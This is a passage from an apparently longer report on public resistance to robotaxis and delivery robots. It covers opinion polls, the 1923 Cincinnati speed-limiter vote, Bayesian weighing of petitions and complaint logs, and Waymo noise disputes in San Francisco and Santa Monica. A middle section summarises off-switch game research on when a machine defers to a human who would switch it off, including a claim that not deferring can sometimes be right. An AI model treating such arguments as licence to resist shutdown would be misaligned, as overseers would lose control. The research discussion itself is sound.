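GrowSF's *Everybody loves Waymo* (2025) attributes the rise mainly to familiarity, arguing that people are cautious about new technology but "quickly change their minds as they get used to ...". That may be part of the answer, but the cars also changed between the two polls. In mid-2023, most robotaxis that people met after dark were probably Cruise's, and the first poll came a few weeks after a Cruise car and a fire truck collided. By July 2025, Cruise's robotaxis were gone. FM3 used the same wording in both polls, but in 2023 that wording mostly referred to the cars of a company that regulators were about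 to shut down. GrowSF also says that incidents involving Cruise contributed to the earlier skepticism.

Waymo's driving may also have won people over. When FM3 asked supporters for their reasons, 30% said the cars were safer than human drivers and 18% called them dependable or efficient. These are judgments about performance, though people needed some experience of the cars to form them. FM3 asked only supporters, but opponents' reasons would have been more useful here because they could have shown whether the complaints of 2023 had been resolved or people had merely stopped minding.

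The earlier opposition was largely a sound warning if Cruise's exit explains most of the rise, but mostly fear of the new if familiarity explains it. A 2023 poll that asked about Cruise and Waymo separately could have distinguished between these explanations, because people who were nervous about all driverless cars would have rated the two companies about the same.

The blackout of December 2025 provides a rough second test. Some months later, the *San Francisco Chronicle* polled 1,077 registered voters. In its story, republished by Mass Transit, 42% called self-driving cars "a good thing," 18% reacted negatively and 39% had mixed feelings. GrowSF's 67% support was much higher, but its question offered no middle option. The polls would agree almost exactly if about two-thirds of the people with mixed feelings would have chosen support when pressed. So the blackout doesn't seem to have turned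 the city against robotaxis, although measuring a smaller drop would have required a poll with the same wording just before it.

The *Chronicle*'s middle option is useful because it records mixed views. Jeffrey Tumlin, San Francisco's former transportation chief, credits the cars with keeping to the speed limit but objects to congestion and to their stopping in bike lanes. In GrowSF's poll, he would have had to pick a side, and the result would not have shown his objections.

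The *Chronicle* also found a wide political gap. Moderates favored the cars 54% to 10%, while progressives opposed them 30% to 25%. Progressives and moderates share the same streets, so familiarity and the cars' behavior are unlikely to explain the gap, and progressives probably aren't much more likely to drive taxis. Tumlin thinks progressives are more suspicious of technology that displaces workers. Brad Templeton, a self-driving car consultant, suspects they distrust large corporations or artificial intelligence. Both are describing values, which none of the three explanations covers well.

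Templeton nonetheless expects the anxiety to fade, as it did with elevators, which also used to have drivers. But manufacturers added safety brakes and doors that lock between floors while the public was getting used to elevators, so their history, like GrowSF's polls, doesn't show whether familiarity or improved safety reduced the anxiety.

### Does riding in one change people's minds?

Nationally, opponents still outnumber supporters. For *Driverless Cars* (2026), YouGov asked 1,112 adult citizens from its online panel in May 2026 whether they would support or oppose allowing driverless taxis in their own city or town. The survey found 31% in support, 51% opposed and 18% unsure. Only 19% believed that such taxis were already available where they lived, so most people were judging without local experience of them.

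Many people probably overestimate the danger of driverless cars. YouGov asked which car is safer to encounter as a pedestrian at a crosswalk, and 61% chose one driven by an average person, while 11% chose a driverless one. Waymo's record with pedestrians suggests that the driverless car is safer, at least when it is one of Waymo's, which make up most American robotaxis. This mismatch is the best evidence in the polls that unfamiliarity explains part of the opposition.

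People who have ridden in a driverless car are much more comfortable with the idea than people who haven't. In Pew Research Center's *5% of Americans say they've ridden in a driverless car*, a survey of 5,119 adults in February 2026, 40% of past riders said they would be extremely or very comfortable riding in one, compared with 5% of everyone else. Batur and Pendyala, in *America meets the self-driving car*, report a similar gap from a survey of 8,567 adults in February and March 2026. About 72% of past riders would feel comfortable riding alone, compared with 21% of people who had never ridden in one.

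It is tempting to conclude that a ride cures the fear, but people choose whether to take one. Batur and Pendyala's figures let us work out how much choosing could explain:

1. About 7% of adults have ridden, and 72% of those are comfortable. Comfortable riders therefore make up about 5% of all adults.
2. In the whole sample, 24.7% are comfortable. So about one comfortable person in five has taken a ride.
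3. Uncomfortable riders make up about 2% of all adults, and uncomfortable people about 75%. So about one uncomfortable person in 38 has taken a ride.

If people who already felt comfortable were about eight times as likely to try a robotaxi as those who didn't, the entire gap would appear even if no ride changed anyone's mind. That is a large difference, but it isn't absurd for something that frightens most people. Riding probably reassures some people, and riders were probably also less afraid to begin with.

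Comparing cities has the same problem. Kothari's *Americans Are Warming Up To Robotaxis* describes a survey of more than 3,000 consumers in which 52% of those in Waymo's service areas thought robotaxis should be legal, compared with 34% elsewhere. But Waymo chooses where it operates, and big cities may have been friendlier to robotaxis before any arrived. Marist Poll's *Self-Driving Taxis, October 2025* (2025) reports that in July 2025, 31% of big-city residents, most of whom did not yet have the service, said they would be very likely to try a self-driving taxi, compared with 14% in suburbs and 3% in small towns.

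National opinion mostly hasn't improved as the cars have spread, which suggests that familiarity alone isn't enough. James, in *More Americans See Driverless Car Future; Few Show Interest*, reports that the share of Americans who told Gallup that roads would be safest with only driverless cars fell from 18% in 2018 to 13% in October 2025, while the share who preferred all or mostly human drivers rose from 47% to 58%. Between 2024 and 2026, the share of vehicle owners who could correctly identify full automation rose from 43% to 58%, but their confidence stayed at 39 out of 100 on an index from the consumer research firm JD Power and MIT (*Confidence in Self-Driving Vehicles Remains Stalled*, 2026). However, most Americans still don't live with these cars, and being able to identify full automation isn't the same kind of familiarity.

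Other trends are more favorable. Gallup found that the share of Americans who think AI drives worse than people fell by seven points between 2023 and 2026. YouGov's *Tracking Waymo's appeal* reports that during 2026 Americans' impression of the company got worse even as more of them considered using it. Both changes make sense if people are becoming less afraid to ride in a Waymo while hearing more about the trouble Waymos cause, whereas unfamiliarity alone wouldn't predict the combination.

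Fear has also risen and fallen with the news. AAA, the American drivers' association, found in one survey that 71% of people were afraid to ride in a fully self-driving car, up from 63% a year earlier, and attributed the rise to recent high-profile accidents (*Who's Afraid of Self-Driving Cars?*). CarList's *Self-Driving Technology Concerns On The Rise* reports that in a later survey the figure had jumped from 55% to 68% in a year. Puma's *Fear in Self-Driving Vehicles Persists* puts it at about 60% in 2025. So people do react to events, as the warning view predicts, but the events are not always relevant to robotaxis. CarList links the later rise partly to Tesla's Autopilot, but Autopilot is a driver-assistance system that needs an attentive human at the wheel, so a crash in a private Tesla is poor evidence about a Waymo.

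Three in four people in Batur and Pendyala's survey said communities should have a say in how AI is used in transportation, and past riders agreed about as often as people who had never ridden. The same share wanted to be able to take manual control if something went wrong. Wilson (2026) reports a similar view in *Toronto residents weigh in on driverless Waymo vehicles in new survey*. In November 2026, Torontonians were willing to let Waymo test its cars in the city, but only with a human driver behind the wheel. Companies probably can't rely on familiarity to end demands for oversight.

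### Los Angeles and the questions nobody asks

Los Angeles County residents seem unconvinced, even though Waymos are a common sight in parts of the county. The University of Southern California surveyed 1,280 of them between February and May 2026, and only 5% had used a driverless taxi in the past year, according to *USC Survey Finds Angelenos Wary of Driverless Cars* (2026). In USC's own account, just 9% rate the cars safe from accidents, but only 12% say the same of Uber and Lyft. That difference is small enough to be chance, so residents' doubts about safety don't seem specific to driverless cars.

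About 23% of respondents consider driverless taxis safe from harassment or crime, compared with 17% who say the same of Uber and Lyft, and women account for almost all of the difference. So someone can be wary of the software and still prefer to ride without a stranger at the wheel.

Almost all of these questions are about being a passenger. In YouGov's May survey, the list of possible disadvantages of driverless taxis compared with ordinary ones included technical malfunctions, less privacy and "overly cautious driving", but nothing about blocking buses, fire engines or the car behind. Respondents couldn't use that question to report the complaint that San Francisco's fire department had been making since 2022. Polls, like crash rates, can miss what bystanders experience because someone decided in advance what to count.

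Polls on delivery robots are scarcer and worse. In one national poll, 40% called the robots a good thing and 35% were opposed, but only one American in eleven had seen a delivery robot, and the radio station Alice 96.5's *National Delivery Driver Week*, which reports the poll, doesn't name the pollster. Starship Technologies, which makes the robots, reports 97% approval on US college campuses, according to Robotics 24/7's *Starship Technologies survey reports robots have 97% approval rating*. That is almost the reverse of the Chicago alderman's result, but a manufacturer's campus survey and an alderman's online form reach different people, so the difference is little evidence of whether people come to like the robots after living near them.

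### Whose jobs are people worried about?

Fear for jobs is about as common as fear of malfunctions. In the YouGov survey, 59% named each as a disadvantage. The most detailed study uses 4,631 Americans' answers to a November 2021 Pew survey. About 85% expected ride-hailing and delivery drivers to lose their jobs to driverless cars, while 46% expected the income gap to widen and 6% expected it to narrow, according to UC San Diego's *Americans Don't Just Fear Driverless Cars Will Crash*.

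Very few of those people can have been protecting their own income. According to The Star's *Robotaxis could see 'public backlash' amid job loss fears, study says*, more than 800,000 Californians, or roughly one adult in 40, work for services like Uber and Lyft. Even if all of them fear robotaxis, they are a small part of the 85%. Most people who expect job losses expect other people to lose their jobs. Semafor describes the same pattern in a more recent survey about robots in general, in which Americans thought robots would soon start taking people's jobs, but not their own.

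In the San Diego study, led by Behram Wali, people who knew more about driverless cars, or had more education and income, were more willing to ride in them but also more likely to expect damage to jobs and equality. If unfamiliarity caused the worry about jobs, people who knew more about the cars should have worried less. Narrow self-interest doesn't fit the finding either, because these people were less likely than average to drive for a living.

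Many of Wali's respondents evidently believed that drivers would lose work but wanted to ride in a robotaxi anyway, so holding that belief isn't the same as opposing robotaxis. The data were also collected before most people had seen one. The study does establish that a better safety record wouldn't address the widespread worry about jobs, so Wali recommends retraining and stronger support for displaced workers.

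So Mokyr's account explains resistance well among organized drivers, whose unions lead much of the lobbying, but poorly among the general public. Juma's broader idea of loss explains the public's resistance better, because people can mind their neighbors' losses.

### Cincinnati votes on the speed of cars

Americans once fought over human-driven cars in similar terms. Cars killed nearly 18,000 people in the United States in 1923, many of them pedestrians and children. The death rate per mile driven was more than 15 times today's. Cities held parades and put up monuments for the dead. The historian Peter Norton describes this period in *Fighting Traffic* (2008), including a 1923 campaign in Cincinnati to limit what cars could do.

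More than 42,000 Cincinnati residents signed a petition for an ordinance to require every car in the city to have a mechanical device limiting its speed to 25 miles per hour. Car dealers and motorists' groups campaigned hard against it, and in November voters rejected it by a wide margin.

The petitioners had identified a real harm, and speed was a large part of it. A pedestrian hit at 23 miles per hour has about a 10% chance of dying, and one hit at 42 has about a 50% chance, according to modern estimates from the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety. The remedy was more doubtful, because a limiter would also have slowed cars on empty country roads, and visitors from outside the city wouldn't have had one. The voters may have been right to reject the device even though the harm was real.

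People did get used to cars, as the familiarity view predicts, and opposition faded. But annual traffic deaths rose from nearly 18,000 in 1923 to more than 30,000 in 1930, because driving grew faster than it got safer. A poll tracking support for cars in Cincinnati through the 1920s might have shown a trend much like GrowSF's, and it would have been a poor guide to whether the streets were safe for children.

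Economic interests mattered too, but in 1923 the best-organized ones belonged to the people selling the new technology. Mokyr's example of the weavers can give the impression that only people who lose from an invention have interests to protect.

The idea behind the limiter eventually returned in the European Union, where every new car sold since July 2024 has had to include a system that detects the speed limit and warns or slows a driver who exceeds it, although the driver can override the system. Robotaxis go further because they are programmed to keep to the limit and have no driver who might choose to speed, so Cincinnati's petitioners might have preferred them, at least on speed, to the cars they got.

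### Matching explanations to objections

The warning explanation fits complaints about blocked fire engines, buses and curb ramps. San Francisco's firefighters are a strong case because neither fear of the new nor defense of interests explains their complaints. They have dealt with robotaxis on the job for years, and robotaxis don't threaten their jobs. Emily Ackerman, the wheelchair user who was stuck in a Pittsburgh street because a delivery robot stood on the ramp, had no income at stake either, and being used to the robots would not have helped her get out of the street.

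Unfamiliarity better explains the widespread belief that a driverless car is more dangerous than a human driver at a crosswalk. Waymo's crash data contradict this belief. The fear was more reasonable in San Francisco in 2023, when Cruise's cars were on the street, but people can wrongly apply a justified fear of one company's cars to another's.

Drivers who fear losing work are defending their interests, and their fear is accurate if robotaxis keep expanding. Engineers can't resolve it by improving the cars. The wider public's concern for drivers is closer to sympathy or a view about fairness.

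The public's demand for a say over robotaxis doesn't fit any of these three explanations. Most Americans, including those who have ridden in the cars and liked it, want communities to have some control over them. San Francisco's progressives and its cone protesters object partly to corporate power or to cars as such. These are disagreements about how to run a city, and giving people more rides won't settle them.

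Knowing why someone objects doesn't tell us whether the objection is true. A taxi driver who hopes to keep robotaxis out has good reason to film each one that blocks a bus lane. The video is as good evidence as anyone else's, but the driver is unlikely to film the robotaxis that pass without trouble.

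## How much should a protest change a developer's mind?

A video of a robotaxi blocking a bus lane proves only that it happened once. The car's developer needs to know broader facts, such as whether its cars do this often, and a protest is only indirect evidence of those. Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability, determines how much indirect evidence should change an estimate.

### A petition, a fire log and silence

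Suppose a developer thinks there is a 20% chance that its robotaxis have an obstruction problem that its metrics don't record. (All the numbers in this example are invented.) Residents then send a petition. The developer judges that a petition like this had a probability of 0.6 if the problem exists and 0.3 if it doesn't, since some residents would petition against robotaxis however well they drove. The calculation has three steps:

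1. Turn the 20% into odds by dividing the chance that the problem exists by the chance that it doesn't: 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.25.
2. Multiply the odds by the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the petition is if the problem exists than if it doesn't. Here the ratio is 0.6 / 0.3 = 2, so the new odds are 0.5.
3. Turn the odds back into a probability: 0.5 / 1.5 = 33%.

The same steps work for other evidence. Each row below starts again from 20%.

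| Evidence | Probability if the problem exists | Probability if it doesn't | Likelihood ratio | New estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A petition | 0.6 | 0.3 | 2 | 33% |
| No petition | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.57 | 12.5% |
| Fire crews' logs of blocked engines | 0.5 | 0.02 | 25 | 86% |

If engines are being blocked, crews are less likely to log it than residents are to petition about it, because busy crews may not write anything down. The logs are still much stronger evidence than the petition, because crews would almost never log a blocked engine if nothing had blocked it.

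After the petition alone, the developer should still think the problem probably doesn't exist. But a one-in-three chance of a serious fault can easily justify a check that takes a few days.

The absence of a petition changes the estimate less than the logs do, because people often don't petition about a real problem. Austin's bus drivers, for example, reported nothing while Waymos were illegally passing their school buses. The absence is even weaker evidence where few people would complain in any case. If a petition had a 10% chance of appearing with the problem and a 5% chance without it, its absence would lower the estimated probability of a problem only from 20% to 19%.

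The result also depends on the starting estimate. A developer who begins at 2% would reach only 4% after the petition and 34% after the logs. The likelihoods are also guesses, and writing them down before a petition arrives makes it harder for a developer who wants to dismiss it to decide afterward that residents would have written it anyway.

### People who would protest anyway

A large turnout is weak evidence if most of the people would have come regardless. *Informal Elections with Dispersed Information* (Ekmekci and Lauermann, 2024) models a policymaker who sees only the size of a protest and has to infer from it which of two policies is better. Citizens differ in their private information and in how much they like or dislike taking part. Some enjoy protesting enough to come whatever they know, and others would stay home even if they were sure which policy was better. Turnout is informative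 only because the people between these extremes decide based on what they know, and activists who always come add noise.

How much turnout normally varies can matter more than the turnout itself. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a developer expects 3,000 signatures if its robots have a problem and 2,000 if they don't, and 3,000 arrive. The likelihood ratio is only 1.6 if the number of committed activists typically varies by about 1,000, but 7.4 if it varies by about 500.

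A protest can be more informative when it is difficult to take part in, because people are less likely to join for no reason. Ekmekci and Lauermann find that this difficulty helps most when the policymaker would demand much more evidence than the citizens would before changing course. A robotaxi developer would probably demand much more than a bus passenger would.

Their model also implies that if a policymaker is unlikely to respond to protests, people with real information have little reason to turn up, so the protests become less informative and easier to ignore. Something like this may have happened in California, where local governments learned that the state dismisses their formal protests.

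*A Signaling Model of Informative and Manipulative Political Action* (Lohmann, 2013) likewise concludes that a leader can learn from the size of a movement, although some extremists act regardless of what they know and some apathetic people never reveal what they know. So a developer should compare each group's turnout with the turnout it would normally expect. Taxi drivers have opposed robotaxis nearly everywhere, so one more drivers' rally is little evidence about how the cars behave. A protest by the National Federation of the Blind of California, which supported Waymo's 2026 expansion, would be much stronger evidence.

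### A robot with an off switch

Putting a traffic cone on a robotaxi's hood switches it off for a while. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines when a machine should let a person switch it off. The paper describes a robot that is meant to do what is best for one person but doesn't know exactly what that is. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or announce its plan and wait for the person to allow or stop it.

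Suppose the action would be worth +2 to the person with probability 0.7 and -3 with probability 0.3, while switching off is worth 0. The robot's choices then compare as follows:

- Acting regardless is worth 0.7 × 2 - 0.3 × 3 = 0.5.
- Deferring to a perfectly informed person is worth 0.7 × 2 = 1.4, because the person allows the good action and stops the bad one.
- Deferring to a person who errs with probability *e* is worth 0.7 × 2 × (1 - *e*) - 0.3 × 3 × *e*, which simplifies to 1.4 - 2.3*e*.

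Deferring is therefore better than acting when *e* is below about 0.39. Someone who pressed the switch at random would err half the time, so deferring to them would be worth only 0.25.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove a general version for a person who never errs. Deferring to that person is never worse than the robot's other options, and it is strictly better if the robot thinks the action could turn out either good or bad, because the person's decision gives the robot information about which it is. If the person can make mistakes, the robot has to weigh its own uncertainty against those mistakes. The paper assumes that people err less when more is at stake, while the example here uses one error rate for simplicity.

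A more confident robot has less reason to defer. If the action had a 90% chance of being good, deferring would help only if the person erred less than about 14% of the time. Not deferring can be right. The paper's example is a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't let the toddler switch it off. But if the robot's confidence is misplaced, it will also ignore people who are right. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) points out that a robot with too much doubt can become too inefficient to be useful because it keeps asking.

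If a developer is unsure whether its cars are causing harm, a protest by people who can tell is valuable information, even if those people are sometimes wrong.

### Why a bystander doesn't fit the model

The game has one human player, and the robot's only goal is to serve that person's interests. But a cyclist who puts a cone on a robotaxi wants a clear street, while the passenger wants to get home, so the cyclist may have good reason to stop a trip that benefits people overall. The developer would have to count that stop as an error, and a bystander's rate of such errors could easily exceed 39%.

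People also have a reason to exaggerate when their interests differ from the developer's. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), the person has no incentive to lie to the robot, because the robot's only goal is to satisfy that person's preferences. Waymo has other goals, so a taxi driver who wants robotaxis gone lacks this reason to be candid with the company.

A bystander also sees only one encounter. The developer has logs from millions of miles, but it may not know that its car was blocking a bus that was taking a nurse to work. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) examines what happens when a person and a machine see different things. The machine can always defer to the person without losing anything if its observations add nothing to the person's, and it never needs to defer if the person's observations add nothing to its own. On a street, each side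 usually knows something the other doesn't, so neither result applies.

A robotaxi can also do harm by stopping on a street. If stopping in a live lane has a value of -1, deferring in the earlier example is better only when the person errs less than about 22% of the time.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that the person in their game is the robot's only source of information about its objective. A developer has other sources. It can review the video and ask the fire department before deciding, so it doesn't have to choose between obeying a protester and ignoring one.

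A developer can still learn from an intervention. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, treat many kinds of behavior, including pushing a robot away and turning it off, as choices from which a machine can infer what a person wants. To interpret a choice this way, a developer has to consider what else the person could have done. A firefighter who disables a robotaxi after trying hand signals and the company's hotline probably needs it out of the way, but an activist who goes looking for robotaxis to disable may have no complaint about that particular car.

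### Complaints per mile

A rising number of complaints can make a developer seem to be doing worse even when its complaint rate is falling. If its cars drove 1 million miles and drew 40 complaints one year, then drove 4 million miles and drew 80 the next, complaints fell from 40 to 20 per million miles.

The rate better shows whether the cars have improved, and the total how much trouble the city has to deal with. The lower rate won't do much to reassure residents who get stuck twice as often.

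Austin's records show how hard it is to get a usable rate. City staff compile a log of driverless-car incidents from 311 requests and other departments' reports, but they don't validate the entries or include incidents that people describe only on social media, according to the City of Austin's *Autonomous Vehicles*. Axios' *Austin residents and first responders report issues with robotaxis* (2024) reports that the city tracked 73 complaints from July 2023 to December 2024, including 53 about Cruise and 19 about Waymo. As in San Francisco, these counts can't show which company's cars behaved worse without the number of miles each fleet drove.

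The Dallas Observer (2026) found 31 incidents in the log for the first few months of 2026. A rise would be expected because the cars were driving much more. Waymo's total driverless miles in Austin grew from 10.7 million through December 2025 to 21.1 million six months later. It had driven almost as far there in half a year as in all its earlier driverless service, so if nothing else had changed, the log should have gained about as many Waymo incidents in those six months as in all the time before. The 31 incidents also cover other companies, so dividing them by Waymo's miles would give the wrong rate.

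Miles are a crude measure of exposure. A robotaxi passes far more people in a mile of downtown traffic at 5 p.m. than in a mile of empty road at 3 a.m. It would be better to count pedestrians' complaints per encounter with a pedestrian than per mile.

### Who reports a problem

A complaint rate can also fall because people have stopped complaining, and a quiet neighborhood may have few problems or few people who report them. In *Quantifying Spatial Under-reporting Disparities in Resident Crowdsourcing* (2022), Liu, Bhandaram and Garg, a team from Cornell Tech and New York City's parks department, used duplicate reports to distinguish these cases for problems such as fallen trees. The first report establishes that a problem exists, and later reports show how quickly people there tend to report it.

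Suppose a neighborhood has ten fallen trees, and the city inspects each one 20 days after its first report. Between the first reports and the inspections, residents send in a total of 20 more reports. Ten trees waiting 20 days each makes 200 days of waiting, so each tree gets one report every ten days on average. If people report at a steady average rate, the first report of each tree probably also came about ten days after it fell. The researchers can therefore estimate the delay before the first report, even though nobody observed it.

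They applied the method to more than 100,000 reports to New York's parks department and more than 900,000 to two Chicago departments. Some neighborhoods reported similar problems three times as quickly as others. For a hazardous tree in poor condition, the estimated reporting delay was 2.2 days in Manhattan and 4.3 in Queens. For a less urgent problem with roots, sewers or sidewalks, it was 111 days in Manhattan and 221 in Queens. In New York, people reported faster in areas that were denser, richer and whiter, and that had more college graduates. Chicago also had large differences between neighborhoods, though some demographic factors were related differently to reporting speed there.

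The method won't transfer easily to robotaxis, because a stalled car usually leaves before several people have reported it. But the same model can be used to estimate how much reporting habits could distort the counts. If people take an average of 30 minutes to report a stalled car downtown and 90 minutes in a quieter area, a ten-minute stall would have about a 28% chance of being reported downtown but only 11% in the quieter area. Identical cars would therefore appear to cause more than twice as much trouble downtown.

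A developer that responds only to complaints could make the harm worse. In Chandler, Waymo stopped sending vans to some neighborhoods where residents had complained. If a company moves its vehicles from such neighborhoods to places where people complain less, it may get fewer complaints without reducing the harm.

### Copies, campaigns and publicity

Ten petitions may provide no more evidence than one. In the opening example, one petition raised the developer's estimate to 33%. A second petition from people who had noticed the problem independently would raise it to 50%, and ten independent petitions would raise it above 99%. But if the other nine groups copied the first and would have done so whether or not the problem existed, the estimate should stay at 33%.

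*Protest without Romance*, a thesis on protest movements, finds that participation spills over between groups, and that attention to high-profile media events helps explain short-term surges. A wave of robotaxi protests after a viral video may therefore reflect one incident rather than many.

However, talking to one another doesn't always make people's protests less informative. *Social Groups and the Effectiveness of Protests*, by Battaglini, Morton and Patacchini, reports experiments in which sharing private information within groups changed people's decisions to protest and led to better policy choices. Neighbors who talk may discover that they have all seen the same fault.

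A few people can also produce most of the complaints. In 2025, the Federal Aviation Administration received 26,390 complaints and inquiries about aircraft noise from 6,947 people. Just 168 repeat complainants accounted for 16,291 of them, or 62%, according to FAA's *Responding to the Nation's Aviation Noise Concerns, 2025*. One person in Denton, Texas, sent 3,387, more than nine a day. That person may hear nine loud aircraft a day, but complaints from one home don't show how many people the noise bothers.

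Publicity can increase complaints about a product even when the product hasn't changed. NHTSA found this when it investigated reports of Toyotas accelerating unexpectedly. It identified about 3,050 complaints from January 2000 to early March 2010, and 71% arrived after a widely publicized recall in October 2009. Many described old events. Normally, 64% of complaints to the agency came within a month of the incident, but in early 2010 only 42% of acceleration complaints did, and 26% concerned incidents more than a year old.

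With NASA's help, the agency looked for an electronic cause and found none, but it did find that floor mats and sticking pedals could cause unwanted acceleration. Safety Research & Strategies (2011) disputed how officials had presented the findings, noting that NASA's team had identified scenarios in which engine speed could surge. The dispute doesn't change what we can infer about publicity from the dates.

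Organized campaigns make it easier to object, so each message is weaker evidence. Some messages are also fake. Bots sent 76% of the responses to a 2023 British consultation on smoking and vaping, according to University of Bath's *Study documents attempt at large-scale bot interference in a public health consultation* (2026). The health department had flagged 90,835 of the 118,756 responses, nearly all opposed to restrictions on disposable vapes, and excluded them from its decision. Bot Mutiny's *UK Disposable Vapes Consultation* (2026) reports that none of the flagged responses contained free text, though the researchers couldn't verify the department's method.

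Asking people to write in their own words would be a weak defense against fake letters now that AI can write a different one for each name. Government Technology reports that during an AI-assisted campaign against clean-air rules in Southern California, agency staff contacted a small sample of the supposed writers, and at least three said they hadn't written. The agency's wider attempts to verify the letters were inconclusive, according to Canary Media.

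Support can be fake too. Bowling (2026), in *New Mexico AG finds ‘substantial share’ of Project Jupiter public comments raise concerns*, describes doubtful comments about a planned data center. One resident said someone had submitted comments in favor under her name without her consent. Letters supporting a robotaxi company therefore need the same checks as a petition against it.

### What makes an objection informative

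A few specific complaints can be more useful than thousands of vague ones. In March 2007, NHTSA opened an investigation into a new Lexus model after only five complaints. The cars had kept producing full power after the drivers lifted their feet off the accelerator, in some cases for several minutes. This was so unusual that investigators could look for something the cars had in common. They found a loose floor mat that could trap the pedal, and Toyota recalled the mats.

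The complaints were useful because the drivers described what had happened in enough detail for someone else to check. An engineer can't look up a general claim like "robotaxis are dangerous", but if a driver reports that a Waymo blocked a particular fire station at 5:43 p.m. on a Saturday, the engineer can check the car's log and the dispatch records. If the records contradict the complaint, the developer can fairly dismiss it.

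Independent complaints are stronger evidence because coincidence or copying is less likely to explain why they agree. Five owners' reports of the same strange fault, made before it has been in the news, are stronger evidence than 5,000 signatures on one text. A developer can check for independence by asking whether the complaints come from different people, places and dates, and whether they began before the publicity.

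An objection is also better evidence when making it up is riskier than reporting a real problem. A firefighter who falsely reports that a robotaxi blocked a fire engine risks disciplinary action, while one who reports a real case risks very little, which makes the report credible. Slashing a robotaxi's tires can lead to criminal charges, but the risk is the same whether the car nearly hit the attacker's child or the attacker was just bored. The attack may show how strongly someone feels, but the risk is almost no evidence that the car did something wrong.

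## How can developers learn from resistance responsibly?

A specific complaint helps a developer only if somebody checks it, and a company has a reason not to find fault with its own machines. For example, a woman might call 311 to report that a robotaxi blocked a curb ramp outside a pharmacy for four minutes, starting at 8:10 on Tuesday morning, while a man with a walker waited in the road.

### From a phone call to a decision

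The city and the company could handle her call in six steps:

1. City staff write down the time, the place, the company and what happened, and send the complaint to the company.
2. The company finds the car's log and video and compares them with her account.
3. City and company staff work out what the complaint targets: the car's behavior, the rules its developer gave it, the decision to deploy it, or who gains and who loses.
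4. The company changes its software, its routes or its service, or explains in writing why it won't.
5. The city publishes what happened and what changed.
6. City staff call the woman a few weeks later to ask whether the ramp has stayed clear.

The city should take complaints itself because a company can make its own complaint form hard to find, and nobody outside the company would know how many people gave up. The company has to do some of the checking, since it holds the logs, but a regulator should be able to reopen any case the company dismisses. The regulator wouldn't need to review every dismissal. If the company wrongly dismissed one complaint in ten, a random check of 30 dismissals would have about a 96% chance of finding at least one mistake.

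Who can fix the problem depends on what the complaint is about. If the car failed to detect the ramp, engineers need to improve its detection. If it detected the ramp and followed a rule that allows short stops there, the rule is at fault and better sensors wouldn't help. The woman may also object that nobody asked residents about the cars, which is a question for elected officials. The company shouldn't be the only one classifying complaints, because it could label her an opponent of robotaxis and never deal with the ramp.

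The company is usually best placed to choose the fix. It might mark the ramp as a no-stopping zone on its map, or move the pharmacy's pickup spot around the corner. If people are in danger, a regulator should set a deadline for the fix.

The city or the regulator should publish the result, because companies often keep such details private. At a hearing on the December 2025 blackout, Waymo declined to tell San Francisco's supervisors its ratio of remote workers to vehicles, according to SFCTA.

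The follow-up call isn't enough to show that the problem is gone, since the woman may have started using another pharmacy. The company's logs should also show how often its cars stop on any curb ramp.

### Honking in San Francisco

In late July 2024, Waymo started using a parking lot at Second and Harrison streets in San Francisco, below several apartment buildings. From July 28, its cars honked at each other, often around 4 a.m. One neighbor, Russell Pofsky, said they had woken him more times in two weeks than anything had in the previous 20 years, according to ABC30's *San Francisco residents complain of late-night honking from Waymo driverless cars* (2024).

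The honking came from a safety feature that makes Waymo's cars honk when another vehicle gets too close at low speed, for example when a driver backs out of a parking space without looking. This can prevent a crash on a street, but it also made Waymos honk at each other when they bunched up in the lot on returning to charge. *Waymo exec. joins livestream, apologizes to SF residents for robotaxi honking mess* (Pena, 2024) quotes Vishay Nihalani, Waymo's director of product and operations, who said the company wanted to reduce even the collisions that weren't its cars' fault. Waymo's effort to improve its crash rate disturbed the neighbors' sleep, a harm that crash rates don't measure.

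This complaint was easy to classify, but getting an answer from Waymo was harder. In The Drive's *Waymo Robotaxis Keep Waking Up Neighbors With 4 AM Honking Spree*, one neighbor said "We love having them there" and asked only that the cars stop honking at four in the morning. Randol White, who rides in Waymos himself, contacted the company and felt he was "yelling into the void", according to The New York Sun's *San Francisco Residents Fed Up With Self-Driving Cars That Won't Stop Honking* (2024). Another neighbor, Sophia Tung, pointed two cameras at the lot and started a 24-hour livestream on August 5.

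Waymo's first software fix, in mid-August, stopped the honking in the lot but caused the cars to line up on a nearby street, where they honked that night. The company installed a second fix the next day, according to Newser's *Waymo's Self-Honking Wakes Neighbors*. Engadget's *Waymo director says the company's cars won't honk at each other anymore* reports that the livestream then recorded more honking at 4 a.m. that Saturday. On Monday, August 19, Nihalani appeared on the livestream, apologized, explained the cause and said that all the cars now had the update. Tung said the previous night had been quiet.

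The honking problem lasted about three weeks. The Star's *Her livestream of honking robotaxis got Waymo to fix them* (2024) credits the livestream with adding to the pressure on Waymo, but local news had also covered the honking, so we can't tell how much difference the livestream made. It clearly helped people check the fix, because anyone could see and hear whether the cars were still honking after Waymo announced that they should be quieter.

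### Noise in Santa Monica

A similar complaint in Santa Monica, near Los Angeles, went to court. In October 2023 the city issued permits for two lots on Broadway where robotaxis could charge 24 hours a day, and Waymo started using them in November 2024. Neighbors reported flashing lights, beeping from reversing cars, workers talking at night and lines of cars in the alley. One described being woken by as many as 85 beeps in a row, according to the Santa Monica Daily Press article *Waymo beats Santa Monica to the courthouse with surprise lawsuit*. The city received more than 40 complaints from at least 15 people in 2025.

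In April 2025, Santa Monica officials said that noise from the site was a matter for state agencies, according to Gizmodo's *Waymo and Santa Monica Will Go to Court Over Public Nuisance Allegations*. But by November, the City Council had voted 6 to 0 to demand that the lots close from 11 p.m. to 6 a.m., calling them a public nuisance, a legal term for something that unreasonably interferes with a community's health or comfort. After talks failed, Waymo sued the city in mid-December, and the city sued Waymo a week later.

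By then, Waymo had put up barriers and plants to block light and sound, banned vacuuming from 9 p.m. to 7 a.m. and changed how cars moved through the lots. It also said it had cut the noise of the reverse beeping by more than 90%. If that refers to sound energy, it is a drop of at least 10 decibels, which people generally hear as about half as loud. A beep half as loud can still wake someone, particularly if it repeats 85 times.

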